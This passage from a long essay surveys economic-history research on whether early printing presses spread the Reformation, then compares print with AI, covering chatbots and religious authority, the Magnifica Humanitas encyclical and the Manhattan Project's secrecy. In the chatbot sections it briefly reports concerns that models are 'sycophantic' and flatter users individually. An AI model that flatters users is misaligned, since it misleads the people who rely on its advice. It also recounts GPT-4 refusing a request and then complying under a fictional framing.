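Traits other than size could also distort the comparison. A self-governing city of literate merchants would have attracted printers, and it might have welcomed Luther's ideas even if nobody had printed them. The comparison could then overstate the effect of the press by including the effects of literacy and self-government. It could also understate that effect, because cities with a bishop's seat gave printers steady work, but bishops opposed Luther.

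Researchers usually deal with this by comparing cities that are alike in such traits, which is called controlling for them. Rubin controlled for population, access to water, the population of nearby cities, and whether the city had a university or a bishop. Rubin also controlled for whether the city belonged to the Hanseatic League (a trading alliance of northern towns), whether it was a free imperial city, which answered to no prince, and how far it was from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. All the data describe the cities before the Reformation, so the Reformation cannot have caused these differences between them.

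With these controls, a city with a press by 1500 was no more likely than one without to be Protestant in 1530, but it was 9.4 percentage points more likely in 1560 and 11.0 points in 1600. This is odd because the great wave of pamphlets came in the 1520s, and one would expect the largest effect then. Rubin suspected that the controls had missed something, probably how many people in each city could read before printing arrived. Many of those readers were churchmen, who bought printed books and disliked Luther.

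### How an instrumental variable works

When economists cannot measure a trait, they sometimes look for an instrumental variable, which here means something that made a city more or less likely to get a press but had no other connection with its religion. If they group cities by this variable instead of by whether they had a press, the unmeasured traits should be spread evenly across the groups, much as if the cities had been grouped by lot.

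Rubin's instrument was distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. The first printers elsewhere were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and only a small group knew which alloys to use for casting type. Printing therefore spread outwards from Mainz, and nearby cities were more likely to get a press early.

An example with invented numbers shows how the calculation works. Suppose there are 100 towns near Mainz and 100 far away. In each group, half the towns have a powerful bishop, who buys a lot of printing and opposes Luther.

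| Invented figures | 100 towns near Mainz | 100 towns far from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a press by 1500 | 50 | 20 |
| Towns that are Protestant by 1530 | 50 | 38 |

Suppose that 34 of the 70 towns with a press turn Protestant (49%), and 54 of the 130 without one (42%). A press then seems to raise a town's chance of turning Protestant by 7 percentage points. Suppose also that the near group has 30 more presses and 12 more Protestant towns than the far group. If the extra presses are the only reason for the extra Protestant towns, a press raises that chance by 12 ÷ 30, or 40 points.

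The simple comparison misses most of the presses' effect because the presses are mainly in bishops' towns, which are hard to convert. In this invented example, no bishop's town without a press turns Protestant, while 60% of other towns without one do. A press raises the share by 40 percentage points in both kinds of town. Near Mainz, 40 bishops' towns and 10 other towns have presses. Far from Mainz, 20 bishops' towns and no other towns have them.

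The method assumes that distance from Mainz affects which towns get a press, which we can test with the data, and that it affects religion only through presses, which we can never fully test. Suppose that six of the twelve extra Protestant towns near Mainz converted because merchants on the Rhine brought news by word of mouth. Then the 30 extra presses account for only six conversions, and the true effect is 20 percentage points, half the first estimate.

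### Rubin's estimates

In the real data, doubling a city's distance from Mainz lowered its chance of having a press by about 13 percentage points. The table compares Rubin's ordinary and instrumental-variable estimates, in percentage points. The range is the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard errors in the working paper.

| Protestant by | Effect of a press, ordinary estimate | Effect of a press, using distance from Mainz | Range for the second estimate | Cities used |
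|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1530 | 0.1 | 52.1 | 33 to 71 | 200 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 | 19 to 68 | 361 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 | 1 to 56 | 316 |

These effects are very large, and the largest is now the earliest, as the history of the pamphlets would suggest. The abstract of the journal version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2014), gives a figure only for 1600, when cities with a press by 1500 were "at minimum" 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant. If the margin of error for this figure is similar to the working paper's, the true effect could be less than 29 points.

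Rubin gives several reasons why the effect shrank. Many cities got their first press after 1500, so the group without an early press increasingly included cities with printing. Politics also came to matter more, and the Counter-Reformation won back some places, including Austrian cities that had turned Protestant by 1560. There was also less room for a difference as the Protestant share of German-speaking cities rose from about a third in 1530 to 71% in 1600, by which time a town was usually Protestant whether or not it had an early press.

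The link between pamphlets and Protestantism also faded. In 1530, 43% of the German-speaking cities that had produced religious pamphlets were Protestant, compared with 30% of the others. In 1600, the shares were 72% and 71%.

It is less clear why the instrumental estimates are so much bigger than the ordinary ones. Rubin's explanation, which the invented example follows, is that the Church attracted presses to the cities where it was strongest, which hid the presses' effect. This is plausible, since bishops' seats and university towns were much more likely to have presses. The estimates may also be bigger because the method measures the effect in cities where distance from Mainz decided whether they had a press. Cologne would have had printers wherever Gutenberg had lived. Rubin notes that small towns were the ones for which being close to Mainz mattered, so the 52 points may describe small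 towns better than large ones.

Distance from Mainz has weaknesses as an instrument too. Rubin found no clear link between distance and other traits, such as having a bishop, being a free city or growing quickly. But he could check only recorded traits, and pre-print literacy, the main worry, is not one of them. An earlier study by the economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that cities nearer Mainz grew differently in the sixteenth century, although Rubin's sample shows no such pattern. A town near Mainz was also likely to have neighbours with presses, so pamphlets could reach it from outside.

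Distance had only a modest effect on a town's chance of having a press, so an influence unrelated to printing that made towns at half the distance one point more Protestant would add roughly eight points to the estimated effect of printing.

Rubin's results also depend somewhat on the statistical method. A different way of estimating the same relationship gave weaker results overall and, for 1600, a negative effect that was indistinguishable from zero. The link between distance and presses was also weaker when Rubin looked only at German-speaking cities. The estimates for 1530 and 1560 are more reliable than the one for 1600. There is a good case that early printing helped the Reformation in its first decades, but the exact size of the effect is much less certain.

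### Competing printers

Rubin's data record only whether a city had a press. Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold looked at how many printing firms each city had and what they printed. Their 2015 paper, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, uses more than 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe between 1450 and 1600. It covers over 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. The typical city with printing had two firms on the eve of the Reformation, and each additional firm was associated with about 20% more Protestant content afterwards.

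Nobody had sorted these works by religion, and most of the religious ones were by authors whose beliefs are unknown. Dittmar and Seabold (2017) therefore sorted them by the wording of their titles in *New Media and Market Structure*, a draft whose figures may differ from later versions. They took 459 authors known to be Protestant or Catholic and calculated which phrases in their titles distinguished the two groups. For example, the German for "sermon on the" indicated a Protestant, and "sacrament of the altar" a Catholic. Sixteenth-century titles were long enough for this to work, and the method correctly identified the religion of 86% of the known authors.

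The number of printers in a city mattered. In the draft, having a printer in the decade before the Reformation made a city 16 percentage points more likely to print at least 50 Protestant works between 1518 and 1554, and having two or more added another 34 points.

Dittmar and Seabold explain this by how printers earned their living. City councils were good customers, and they mostly opposed reform at first. A city usually gave its official work to one printer, who therefore had a reason not to offend the council. The known city printers were slow to print Luther. Where there was only one firm, it was generally the official one. Competitors had no such contract to lose, and religious controversy gave them something different to sell. In Basel, where printers had mostly made Latin books for scholars, Adam Petri captured the local market for Luther's works. All five of Strasbourg's main firms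 printed Protestant works, including the one run by Grüninger, who was Catholic.

The link could still exist because lively, open-minded cities had both more printers and more Protestants. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as an instrument. The year a master printer died was largely a matter of chance, but a death could open up a local market. Printers often agreed to limit competition, and these agreements tended to end when the people who had made them died. In 1480 the two biggest printers in Venice, Nicholas Jenson and Johannes de Colonia, formed a syndicate with several smaller ones. Both men died within a year, and the syndicate dissolved.

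Dittmar and Seabold counted the printers in German-speaking cities who died while still in business between 1508 and 1517. They used the deaths of retired printers as a check, since those should not have affected competition. Each death of an active printer was associated with about one more firm in the city over that decade. Using only the variation in firm numbers linked to these deaths, they estimated that an extra firm led to about 134 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554, compared with 35 in the ordinary estimate. Part of the rise in firms may come from the counting method, which included any firm active at some point in the decade, so a printer who died and a successor could count as two firms.

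The draft has weaker evidence that competition favoured Protestants in particular. The ordinary estimates suggest that it did, since extra firms had no clear effect on the total number of Catholic works. But when Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths, they found that an extra firm also raised Catholic output, by about 56 publications. They concede they cannot rule out an equal effect on both sides. Perhaps competition produced more religious argument of every kind, and the Protestants gained more from it because they were the newcomers.

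### Laws, lords and censors

To measure adoption of the Reformation as well as printing, Dittmar and Seabold also collected the laws by which cities reorganised their churches, poor relief and schools. Before 1517, cities that later passed such laws printed similar religious works to cities that did not, but their output then diverged. A city that printed one standard deviation more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 was 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass a Reformation law by 1554. Evidence from printers' deaths suggests a causal link between printing and the laws here too, but the estimate becomes too imprecise to rely on when only neighbouring cities are compared.

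In the 2015 article, competition among printers strongly predicted such laws in cities under a local lord but only weakly in free cities. Dittmar and Seabold conclude that competition mattered most where people otherwise faced the greatest obstacles to organising. Reform was still common in the free cities, and about 50 of the empire's 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation at least for a time. Printers seem to have made less difference there because reform had other ways to succeed.

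Censorship makes all these figures harder to interpret. Printing in Leipzig fell because the duke suppressed it, and in 1521 Nuremberg's council pressed its printers not to publish Lutheran tracts, a few years before the city adopted the Reformation. Censorship was partly a response to the spread of Protestant ideas, so researchers cannot treat it as an independent cause and control for it. Dittmar and Seabold therefore measure competition before 1517. When they study the laws, they count only works printed up to 1521, because most restrictions came later.

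*New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) extends the argument to business. Printers also sold manuals that taught merchants arithmetic, bookkeeping and how to settle debts without moving coin. Cities that printed more of these manuals grew faster. In the 2017 draft, the total number of works a city printed had almost no relation to its growth once the manuals were excluded. The choice of what to print mattered more than the volume, and that choice depended on which printers were competing with each other. This is a reason to pay attention to how few companies develop the most capable AI models.

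### How the Reformation changed printing

The Reformation also influenced printing. In the decade before 1517, only a third of the works printed in the Holy Roman Empire were in everyday languages. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) uses the Universal Short Title Catalogue, a list of all known works from the first two centuries of European printing, to study how this changed.

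The study compares how much output rose after 1517, rather than its level, in cities that would turn Protestant during the century and cities that would stay Catholic. If output in the two groups had followed similar trends before then, the Reformation probably caused any gap that opened afterwards. The earlier trends were similar, and even the levels were close.

In the decade after 1517, the output of religious works in everyday languages rose 50% more in Protestant cities than in Catholic ones, compared with the decade before. Output of works on other subjects later rose more in Protestant cities too, by an extra 26% on average over three decades. Latin printing shows no such gap, which makes it less likely that Protestant cities were simply printing more of everything.

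Catholic cities also printed more religious works in everyday languages. By 1558–1577 their output of these works was more than 50% above its level before the Reformation. In the first two decades, it rose more in Catholic cities with a Protestant city nearby, presumably because the Church found it harder to insist on Latin when readers had an alternative close by. Among Protestant cities, the increase was larger where people spoke a dialect close to Wittenberg's. Luther's German was easier for them to read, and it gave printers and writers there a common written form.

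Protestant cities also opened many more schools that taught in German than Catholic ones did in the two decades after the Reformation. Hardly any city in either group had such schools before it. Linguists date the permanent shift from Latin to German in print much later, to the middle of the seventeenth century. Latin works had outnumbered those in everyday languages again towards the end of the sixteenth.

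These findings complicate the claim that the press caused the Reformation. Printers in 1500 worked mostly in Latin for a small public. The reformers helped create the mass readership that people associate with Gutenberg by writing in German and demanding schools that would teach it. Rubin's study uses presses that existed by 1500, so it avoids counting this feedback as an effect of the press, but the feedback must have helped keep the movement going.

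### Whether the German pattern held elsewhere

Almost all of this evidence comes from the Holy Roman Empire. Rubin's instrumental estimates exclude cities in Italy, Spain, Portugal, England and Scandinavia because every city in each of those places ended up on the same side of the Reformation, leaving nothing to compare. Most of the 200 to 361 remaining cities were in the empire. The empire suits the method because its many small governments had different policies, but relying on it limits the conclusion. Becker, Pfaff and Rubin (2016), in *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation*, a survey of the statistical research, call the empire "just one case" and say that extending its lessons requires studying each other place in its own context. They also think economists should pay more attention to historical evidence when choosing instruments.

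In *The reformation and the book* (2004), the historians Andrew Pettegree and Matthew Hall surveyed publishing across Europe and then examined France closely. They found that regions organised their print trades in radically different ways, which helped controversial books circulate in some places and hindered them in others. France departed from the German model in almost every respect. Pettegree and Hall therefore questioned whether print and Protestantism had any natural affinity.

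The difference between Germany and France fits Dittmar and Seabold's findings rather well. German printing was spread over many cities under many rulers, and punishments for printing forbidden works were fairly light. French printing was concentrated in Paris and Lyon, under a single crown, and the penalties were harsher. If the press had its effect in Germany because printers competed and censors were weak, we would expect it to have helped Protestants less in France.

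Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin raised an older objection, about what "cause" means, in their history of the book, *L'Apparition du livre* (1958). They dismissed "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press", although they credited the reformers with the first propaganda campaign in print. Rubin quotes the dismissal and asks whether the thesis is so ridiculous.

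Rubin's figures cannot settle that disagreement. They compare cities with and without presses in a Europe where the Reformation was already under way, and even people in cities without a press heard sermons by preachers who had read the pamphlets. The figures show that a press made a city more likely to join the movement, but not what would have happened if nobody had invented the press, and Rubin concedes that no such history exists to compare with. The earlier Hussite revolt is still the best evidence that a movement of this kind could begin without the press.

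The statistics support the narrower claim that in the German lands, where a city's religion was open to dispute, an early press made Protestantism considerably more likely for several decades, especially if printers had to compete for customers. By 1600 its estimated effect was no greater than that of politics. In Rubin's instrumental estimates for that year, having had an early press and being a free imperial city each raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 29 percentage points, and being half as far from Wittenberg raised it by about 24.

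## The printing press and AI compared feature by feature

In the German lands, presses helped the Reformation most where printers competed and no ruler shut them down. People who compare the press with AI usually start from the size of the change rather than from conditions like these, and they draw very different lessons.

Tom Wheeler, writing for Brookings, argues that the printing press mattered less than its secondary effects, which he says included the Reformation and the scientific method. He therefore wants governments to supervise AI's effects on people, since nobody can dictate how thousands of separate models behave. Existing law already covers old abuses such as fraud, but he thinks unforeseen effects will need new agencies with faster procedures. His precedent is Pope Leo X's decree of 1515. Wheeler writes that Leo could not control the presses, so he tried to control what they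 printed. Wheeler admits that the decree was ham-handed, but the bigger problem is that it failed. Leo relied on officials who answered to other rulers, and a regulator who supervises AI's effects would also need officials to cooperate.

The historian Ada Palmer (2023) urges calm in *We are an information revolution species*. New ways of handling information have kept arriving for twenty generations, and she regards such upheaval as the normal state of human life. She stresses that print arrived in stages and that scribes and quill-makers faced the loss of their livelihoods along the way, so she argues that governments should prepare safety nets and retraining. She expects AI to move faster than print did, but thinks we have an advantage over Gutenberg's contemporaries because we understand safety nets. This slightly underrates the German cities that reorganised poor relief during the Reformation.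 Palmer also holds that giving more people the means of expression always helps to spread power. The sixteenth century doesn't fit that claim well, since princes and town councils gained most of the authority that Rome lost.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, argued in 2023 with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher that printing and AI work in opposite directions, because printing led to a profusion of human thought and AI distils it. By contrast, in *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans grouped large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies as cultural and social technologies that let people use what others have already learned. They think it is a mistake to treat these models mainly as intelligent agents.

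Yuval Noah Harari comes close to the view that Farrell's group rejects. In remarks reported in International Business Times UK's *Historian Warns That AI Will Control Religions like Judaism, Christianity and Islam*, he says that Gutenberg's press printed as many Bibles as Gutenberg wanted but "did not create a single new page", whereas AI "can even write a new Bible". If Harari is right, some authority will pass to AI itself, whereas the view of Farrell's group implies that AI will rearrange authority among people, as print did.

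### The press as a metaphor

Some media scholars think the press is a poor guide to any digital technology. The comparison has been made many times. Marshall McLuhan used Gutenberg to explain the electronic age in 1962, James Dewar of the RAND Corporation applied the comparison to the internet in the 1990s, and later books include *From Gutenberg to Google* and *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*. Wheeler's own book is *From Gutenberg to Google and on to AI*.

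The scholars' main complaint is that the metaphor is vague, and that people like it for that reason. The historian Leo Marx made a similar point about the word "technology", which came into general use to describe systems like the railway. The engine was a small part of a railway, which also included track, capital, trained staff and laws about the width between the rails, and the one word covered all of it. Similarly, somebody who calls AI the new printing press may mean the wooden machine, the book trade, the spread of reading or the Reformation, without having to say which.

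The metaphor also suggests that a machine changed the world suddenly and by itself, which few historians of media now believe. Raymond Williams showed that television could have developed in several directions before it settled into one, with a worse picture than engineers could have provided. But a start-up can attract investors more easily by promising a revolution than by promising slow change that depends on its customers, and publishers face the same temptation. Asa Briggs and Peter Burke subtitled their social history of the media *From Gutenberg to the Internet*, then warned readers inside that the story has no clear starting point.

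Another objection is that the comparison treats the computer as a communication device and leaves out its other uses. This seems right, and it limits the analogy. We may learn something from print about AI that answers questions, but little about AI that writes software.

Defenders can fairly reply that a commercial motive does not make a comparison false, and that some versions do not imagine a sudden break. Palmer, for example, describes print as a series of changes over decades. The criticism does apply to Wheeler, who writes that AI "took on a life of its own" once it escaped from the laboratory. Writers can avoid vagueness by saying which property of the press they mean.

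### Site, logic and mechanism

Qadri and colleagues, who work at Google Research, have a procedure for doing that. They describe each technology in a comparison by three coordinates.

1. The epistemic site is the point in people's dealings with knowledge where the technology comes in. One machine can have different effects at different sites. The telegraph changed news by getting bare facts to newspapers quickly, and it changed commodity trading by making modern speculation possible.
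2. The governing logic is the principle by which the technology organises its material. A library index works by pointing, since each entry sends the reader to a place where somebody has written something. A language model works by inference, and produces whatever answer its training makes probable.
3. The technical mechanism is the physical or computational operation that carries out the principle. A card catalogue and a web search engine both point, but the catalogue does it with cards in drawers and the search engine by ranking pages.

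With these settled, one can sort a technology's consequences into structural ones, which the mechanism produces wherever people use it, and contingent ones.

They apply the same comparison to the index and the encyclopedia. An index shows readers where a claim comes from, which helps them judge it. A sentence by Jane Austen and a post on Reddit may make the same point, but people read them differently because they know the source. A language model can put both into the same even prose. An encyclopedia also condenses its subject, but a named contributor is responsible for the entry and other scholars can challenge it. A model's answer rests only on patterns in its training text, as adjusted by the developer. Qadri and colleagues consider this loss of information about sources structural. Developers can add links or have the model look up documents before it answers, but the user still reads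 the model's rewording.

For the press, they count exact copying as structural and the split in the Church as contingent. The historical record supports the second judgement, since so much depended on Frederick the Wise's protection and the emperor's absence. But Adrian Johns's work on London's unreliable editions suggests that calling exact copying structural is too simple. Printers corrected mistakes during a print run, so two copies of the same edition could differ.

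The same doubt applies to AI. Qadri and colleagues admit that the line is open to dispute, and ask whether the opacity of models is inevitable or comes from companies' choices, such as keeping training data secret and spending too little on research into how models work internally. A defect can look structural for a long time because nobody has done the work to fix it.

### A German Bible and a chatbot

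The religious version of the analogy usually compares a Bible printed in the reader's own language with a chatbot that gives religious advice.

| | Printed vernacular Bible | Chatbot giving religious counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic site | Finding out what scripture says | Finding out what to believe or do in one's own situation |
| Governing logic | A fixed text that readers can cite and compare | A probable answer, composed for one person |
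| Technical mechanism | Inked metal type, pressed onto sheet after sheet | Prediction of one word fragment after another, sometimes after a search of chosen documents |
| Structural consequence | Many people can own nearly the same words | The user cannot fully trace where the words came from |
| Contingent consequences | Which translation and notes people read, and whether the ruler allows it | Which documents the model searches, how often it mentions God, and whether it suggests seeing a priest |

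A German in 1500 who wanted advice about a sin or a dying parent went to confession, which the Church had required at least once a year since the council of 1215, rather than to a Bible. The nearest thing in print was a short work such as Luther's advice on confession and prayer. Pastoral pamphlets are therefore a better comparison for chatbots than the Bible is, and they also offer better evidence, because pamphlets are what historians know most about.

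Anonymous pamphlets also make print and AI more alike than they first appear, since readers of pamphlets often could not trace the words to a source either. But those readers had a shared text to argue about. Catholic controversialists replied to anonymous works line by line, which nobody can do with an AI answer that appeared once on someone else's phone.

Developers and religious bodies can still make choices about the consequences in the contingent row. Qadri and colleagues suggest that, where the stakes are high, models should be confined to summarising a fixed collection that outsiders can check. Magisterium AI comes close to this. According to an Economist article carried by Mint, the chatbot, from the Catholic start-up Longbeard, draws on a selected library of Church doctrine and scholarship. Its users know whose doctrine they are getting, though the model still generates the wording.

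Governments can also choose which religious values AI models reflect. Qatar is backing Fanar, a family of Arabic-first models designed to reflect Islamic values and answer questions about the faith. Fanar is probably the nearest modern counterpart to a German prince who settled his territory's religion and then hired theologians to teach it. More rulers like this would support the prediction that AI will split religious authority as print did. The comparison is loose because a prince could shut down rival preachers, while Qataris can still use other chatbots on their phones.

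### Copying and generating

Harari is right that the printing press had no ideas about the Bible, but the people who used it did, and thousands of buyers read Luther's slanted wording and marginal notes as scripture. People can also create new holy books without AI. Joseph Smith published the Book of Mormon in 1830, and millions of people now revere it. A model could write a hundred gospels in an afternoon, but a text becomes scripture only when a community treats it as scripture.

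AI's ability to generate text matters much more for commentary. Most readers of a printed Bible still wanted somebody to explain it, and the clergy kept that work in Protestant and Catholic towns alike. A chatbot can explain a text at any hour, in any tone, and answer follow-up questions. AI therefore affects a part of the clergy's job that print left largely unchanged, so the analogy may understate the threat to them.

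On this feature, the evidence favours Harari's version, in which authority moves to the machine, rather than the usual conclusion that authority will scatter among individual readers. Someone who takes a chatbot's word over the priest's has changed guides but may be no more independent than before.

### One page or many answers

People who bought a Luther pamphlet in Erfurt read more or less the same text as people in Strasbourg. They could quote it to one another, preach from it and bring it to the town council. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the answer depends on how the user phrased the question. Waleed Kadous, who developed Ansari, a chatbot for Muslims, told The Economist that models are often "sycophantic" and focus on the user rather than the user's community. He worries that believers will drift towards practising their faith more individually.

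Private answers from chatbots should make belief more varied, but they make it harder for whole towns to change sides together, as happened in the 1520s. A hundred people who have each come to their own understanding of purgatory with a chatbot's help have not formed a new church, and they may not even know that they disagree. This difference supports the claim that authority will fragment if the claim is about individual beliefs, but weakens it if the claim is about organised rivals to the existing churches.

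The answers may be less varied than they look, though. CEFE AI, a research initiative that involves several faith-based universities, put 150 questions about grief, relationships, morality and similar matters to 27 large language models. Mint reports that the models brought religion into only 5–16% of their answers, while people surveyed by CEFE AI thought religious ideas would be relevant in 45–59% of cases. Faith-based universities have an interest in such a result, and the paper was still forthcoming, but in The Economist's own analysis, OpenAI's models were also more secular than the respondents in any country.

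If models from different companies lean in the same direction, their users still get something like a common text. Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese government minister, fears a "flattening" of beliefs for this reason and wants people to be able to customise the models they use. The figures don't show whether the variety of the answers or their common slant has the stronger effect. Finding out would require tracking users' beliefs over several years.

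### Many printers and few developers

Leo X's licensing system failed partly because a book banned in Leipzig could come out in Erfurt. Wheeler thinks AI has escaped control in the same way. Gutenberg's design was what we would now call open source, because others could copy and improve it. Wheeler cites an estimate of more than 8,000 open-source generative models on the code-sharing site GitHub, and by this reasoning the number of large companies hardly matters.

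The count of 8,000 overstates how many independent developers there are. Many open models are adaptations of a few that well-funded organisations trained at great expense, much as most copies of Luther's works on sale in 1520 were reprints. But Wheeler has a point, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones. A government that wanted to stop its citizens from using a chatbot it objected to would face a problem similar to Duke George's.

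Most of the argument still points towards central control, and an experiment by Palmer helps to explain why. She asked GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's earlier models, for a speech in favour of taking the vote from the poor, and it wrote one. Its successor, GPT-4, refused and gave her a short lecture on voting as a defence against tyranny, though it wrote the speech once she explained that it was for the villain in a play. Palmer found the change encouraging. But it also shows that a developer can change what its model will write for every customer at once, a power that no censor of the 1520s had. If a printer disliked a pamphlet and turned it down, the author could try another shop.

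In the German towns, extra printing firms led to more Protestant works, partly because newcomers wanted something different to sell. Small religious companies are similarly serving a demand that the large AI developers neglect, as Adam Petri of Basel did with Luther, and believers can choose among Magisterium AI, Ansari, GitaGPT, Salaam World and others. But printers owned their presses, while firms such as Gloo sell "harnesses", which are guardrails and monitoring that keep a chatbot in line with a theology, and whoever trained the underlying model still controls it. Longbeard has gone further and developed its own small language model, Ephrem.

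### Reading the source and receiving the answer

With a Bible at home, William Tyndale's ploughboy could have checked what the priest told him. Qadri and colleagues, by contrast, describe the user of a language model as a passive recipient of a finished answer. People using a catalogue or a search engine had to compare and choose between results, and they sometimes came across things they had not asked for. A language model finds the answer for them. If this description is right, a ploughboy who asked a chatbot about the Bible would be in roughly the same position as before Tyndale, relying on someone else's account of the book.

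The contrast makes the sixteenth century look better than it was. Most people then learned the new doctrines by listening to preachers, so they received finished answers too, and even Luther's New Testament came with notes. A chatbot's user can also ask for the opposing view or for the passage an answer rests on, while a listener in a Strasbourg church could hardly interrupt the sermon to ask.

AI may even make sources easier to reach. Near the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, Longbeard's robots scan old books, manuscripts and codices for the company's library. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs Longbeard, says that scholars have long struggled to make this material accessible. Whether people go on from the chatbot's summary to the codex depends on their habits and on how the product works. The difference between sources and answers counts against the analogy for people who stop at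 the answer, but the technology alone doesn't determine how many people do, so their share has to be measured.

### Chatbots and clergy

There is little evidence that clergy are losing authority to chatbots. Mint reports Sanders's statement that Magisterium AI has millions of users across 190 countries, but this is a company's account of its own product. CEFE AI calculated that religious queries made up roughly 5% of a public data set of millions of chatbot conversations, but the figure doesn't show who asked the questions or why. Shaza Nasheha, a 37-year-old Muslim in Singapore, often asks ChatGPT to explain Islamic concepts. Without it, some people like her would have asked an imam, others would have used a search engine, and others would not have asked at all. Only the first group is turning to chatbots instead of clergy, and even they may still accept the imam's ruling when it matters.

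Clergy have several different worries about AI. David Wingate of CEFE AI expects faith to weaken if companies build secular assumptions into it, because a user who says that life feels meaningless may get self-help advice and never hear of a priest or rabbi. Juewei Shi, a Buddhist nun of the Fo Guang Shan order, is more concerned about character. She fears that people who are used to artificial comfort will not cope with suffering or with other, flawed people. Steven Croft, a retired Anglican bishop, talks of a world "seduced by narcissistic chatbots". Printed books could mislead people, as Roman inquisitors often complained, but they could not flatter readers individually, so the history of print offers no help with this kind of flattery.

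The models' slant also differs between religions. A second, forthcoming CEFE AI study, which Mint also describes, found that chatbots viewed conversion to Catholicism more favorably than joining the Jehovah's Witnesses. Small or unpopular faiths may therefore have more to lose from AI than large ones. The reverse was mostly true in the 1520s, when the established Church had the most to lose from print and outsiders found it useful.

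Some people have already gone outside the established religions. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, describes "religious improvisation", in which people who talk intensely with chatbots and with other such users form loosely organised new faiths. One group, Theta Noir, awaits MENA, a future superintelligence with godlike powers. Although people run them, these groups are the closest thing so far to Harari's new Bible.

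Many clergy are enthusiastic users of AI. Churches in Western countries are short of priests and have more paperwork than they used to. Christopher Benek, a pastor in Miami, uses AI for administration and research that once took hours, which gives him more time to study the Bible and meet people. Some pastors have trained AI "twins" of themselves on their old sermons. Others object to using it to preach. Gerrit Gong, one of the leaders of the Mormon church, says that people should rely on their own feeling and inspiration, and the church discourages sermons written by AI. Models may also misquote scripture. The clergy's enthusiasm is little guide to how AI will affect the church. Churchmen were among Gutenberg's best customers, and the Reformation began more than sixty years after he started printing.

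### Magnifica humanitas

Pope Leo XIV signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), Leo warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, an impressive achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and reduces people to data. In Genesis, the builders of Babel share one language and work on one project, so the image fits the fear that AI will concentrate authority better than the fear that it will disperse it.

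Leo also argues that technology is never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it". Palmer argues nearly the opposite about AI, that the dangers lie in how we manage its arrival and not in the technology itself. She compares it to a precious elixir in a leaky cup, where the cup is the copyright system and the other arrangements that already leave artists poor. Both think human choices decide the outcome, but they disagree about when people make those choices. Leo thinks some of them are built into the technology before the public receives it, and CEFE AI's figures on secular answers give that view some support. Palmer's view fits the printing press better, since a press that printed Luther one week could print Emser the next.

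The day after signing the encyclical, Leo set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it. In a commentary with the same title as the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Jesuit Antonio Spadaro (2026) writes that the encyclical's publication made the Church the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the AI era. This is hard to accept, because UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021 and Pope Francis addressed the G7 on the subject in 2024.

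The Church also tries to influence AI in a new way. Leo X threatened printers with excommunication and fines, but he could not talk to all of them because they worked in hundreds of towns. Leo XIV cannot fine a software company, but the Church can talk to the few firms that matter. American technology executives have met Catholic leaders for years at the Minerva Dialogues. Anthropic consulted Catholic thinkers, among others, when it drafted the "constitution" that sets out how its Claude models should behave. Its co-founder Chris Olah spoke in Rome at the presentation of the encyclical. An AI researcher at a large Silicon Valley firm told The Economist that the encyclical has made it easier for developers to ask ethical questions about what they are building.

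The Church can give its views in these conversations but has no veto. Kadous, who has attended Anthropic's meetings with people of various faiths, complains that Claude's constitution and OpenAI's equivalent mostly "omit religion", and that secular humanism has had far more influence on the laboratories. Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's research on what it calls wisdom traditions, says the company takes care not to align its model with any one of them.

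## The Manhattan Project as a case study for AI

People usually invoke the Manhattan Project for its speed and size, but the attempts to keep the bomb secret, limit its use and put it under international control are at least as relevant to AI. Most of those attempts failed. For a few years, some of the physicists who worked on the bomb had been almost the only people who knew that it might be possible. Yet the project's physicists ended up able to advise the American government but not to stop it, much as religious leaders can advise the AI companies that consult them but cannot stop them.

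### Szilárd's attempts at secrecy

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd, a refugee in London, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, could split an atom and release two more neutrons, those would split two atoms, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would split a kilogram of uranium in around a millionth of a second. Szilárd did not yet know of an element that behaved this way. He patented the idea and in 1936 handed the patent to the British Admiralty, which could keep it out of print. Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, writes less exactly that Szilárd kept the idea secret for six years.

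The missing element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, a former colleague exiled in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. Szilárd, by now in New York, asked physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish anything about the neutrons that fission released. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 reported that each fission released three or four neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. Within days physicists in Germany alerted the authorities in Berlin.

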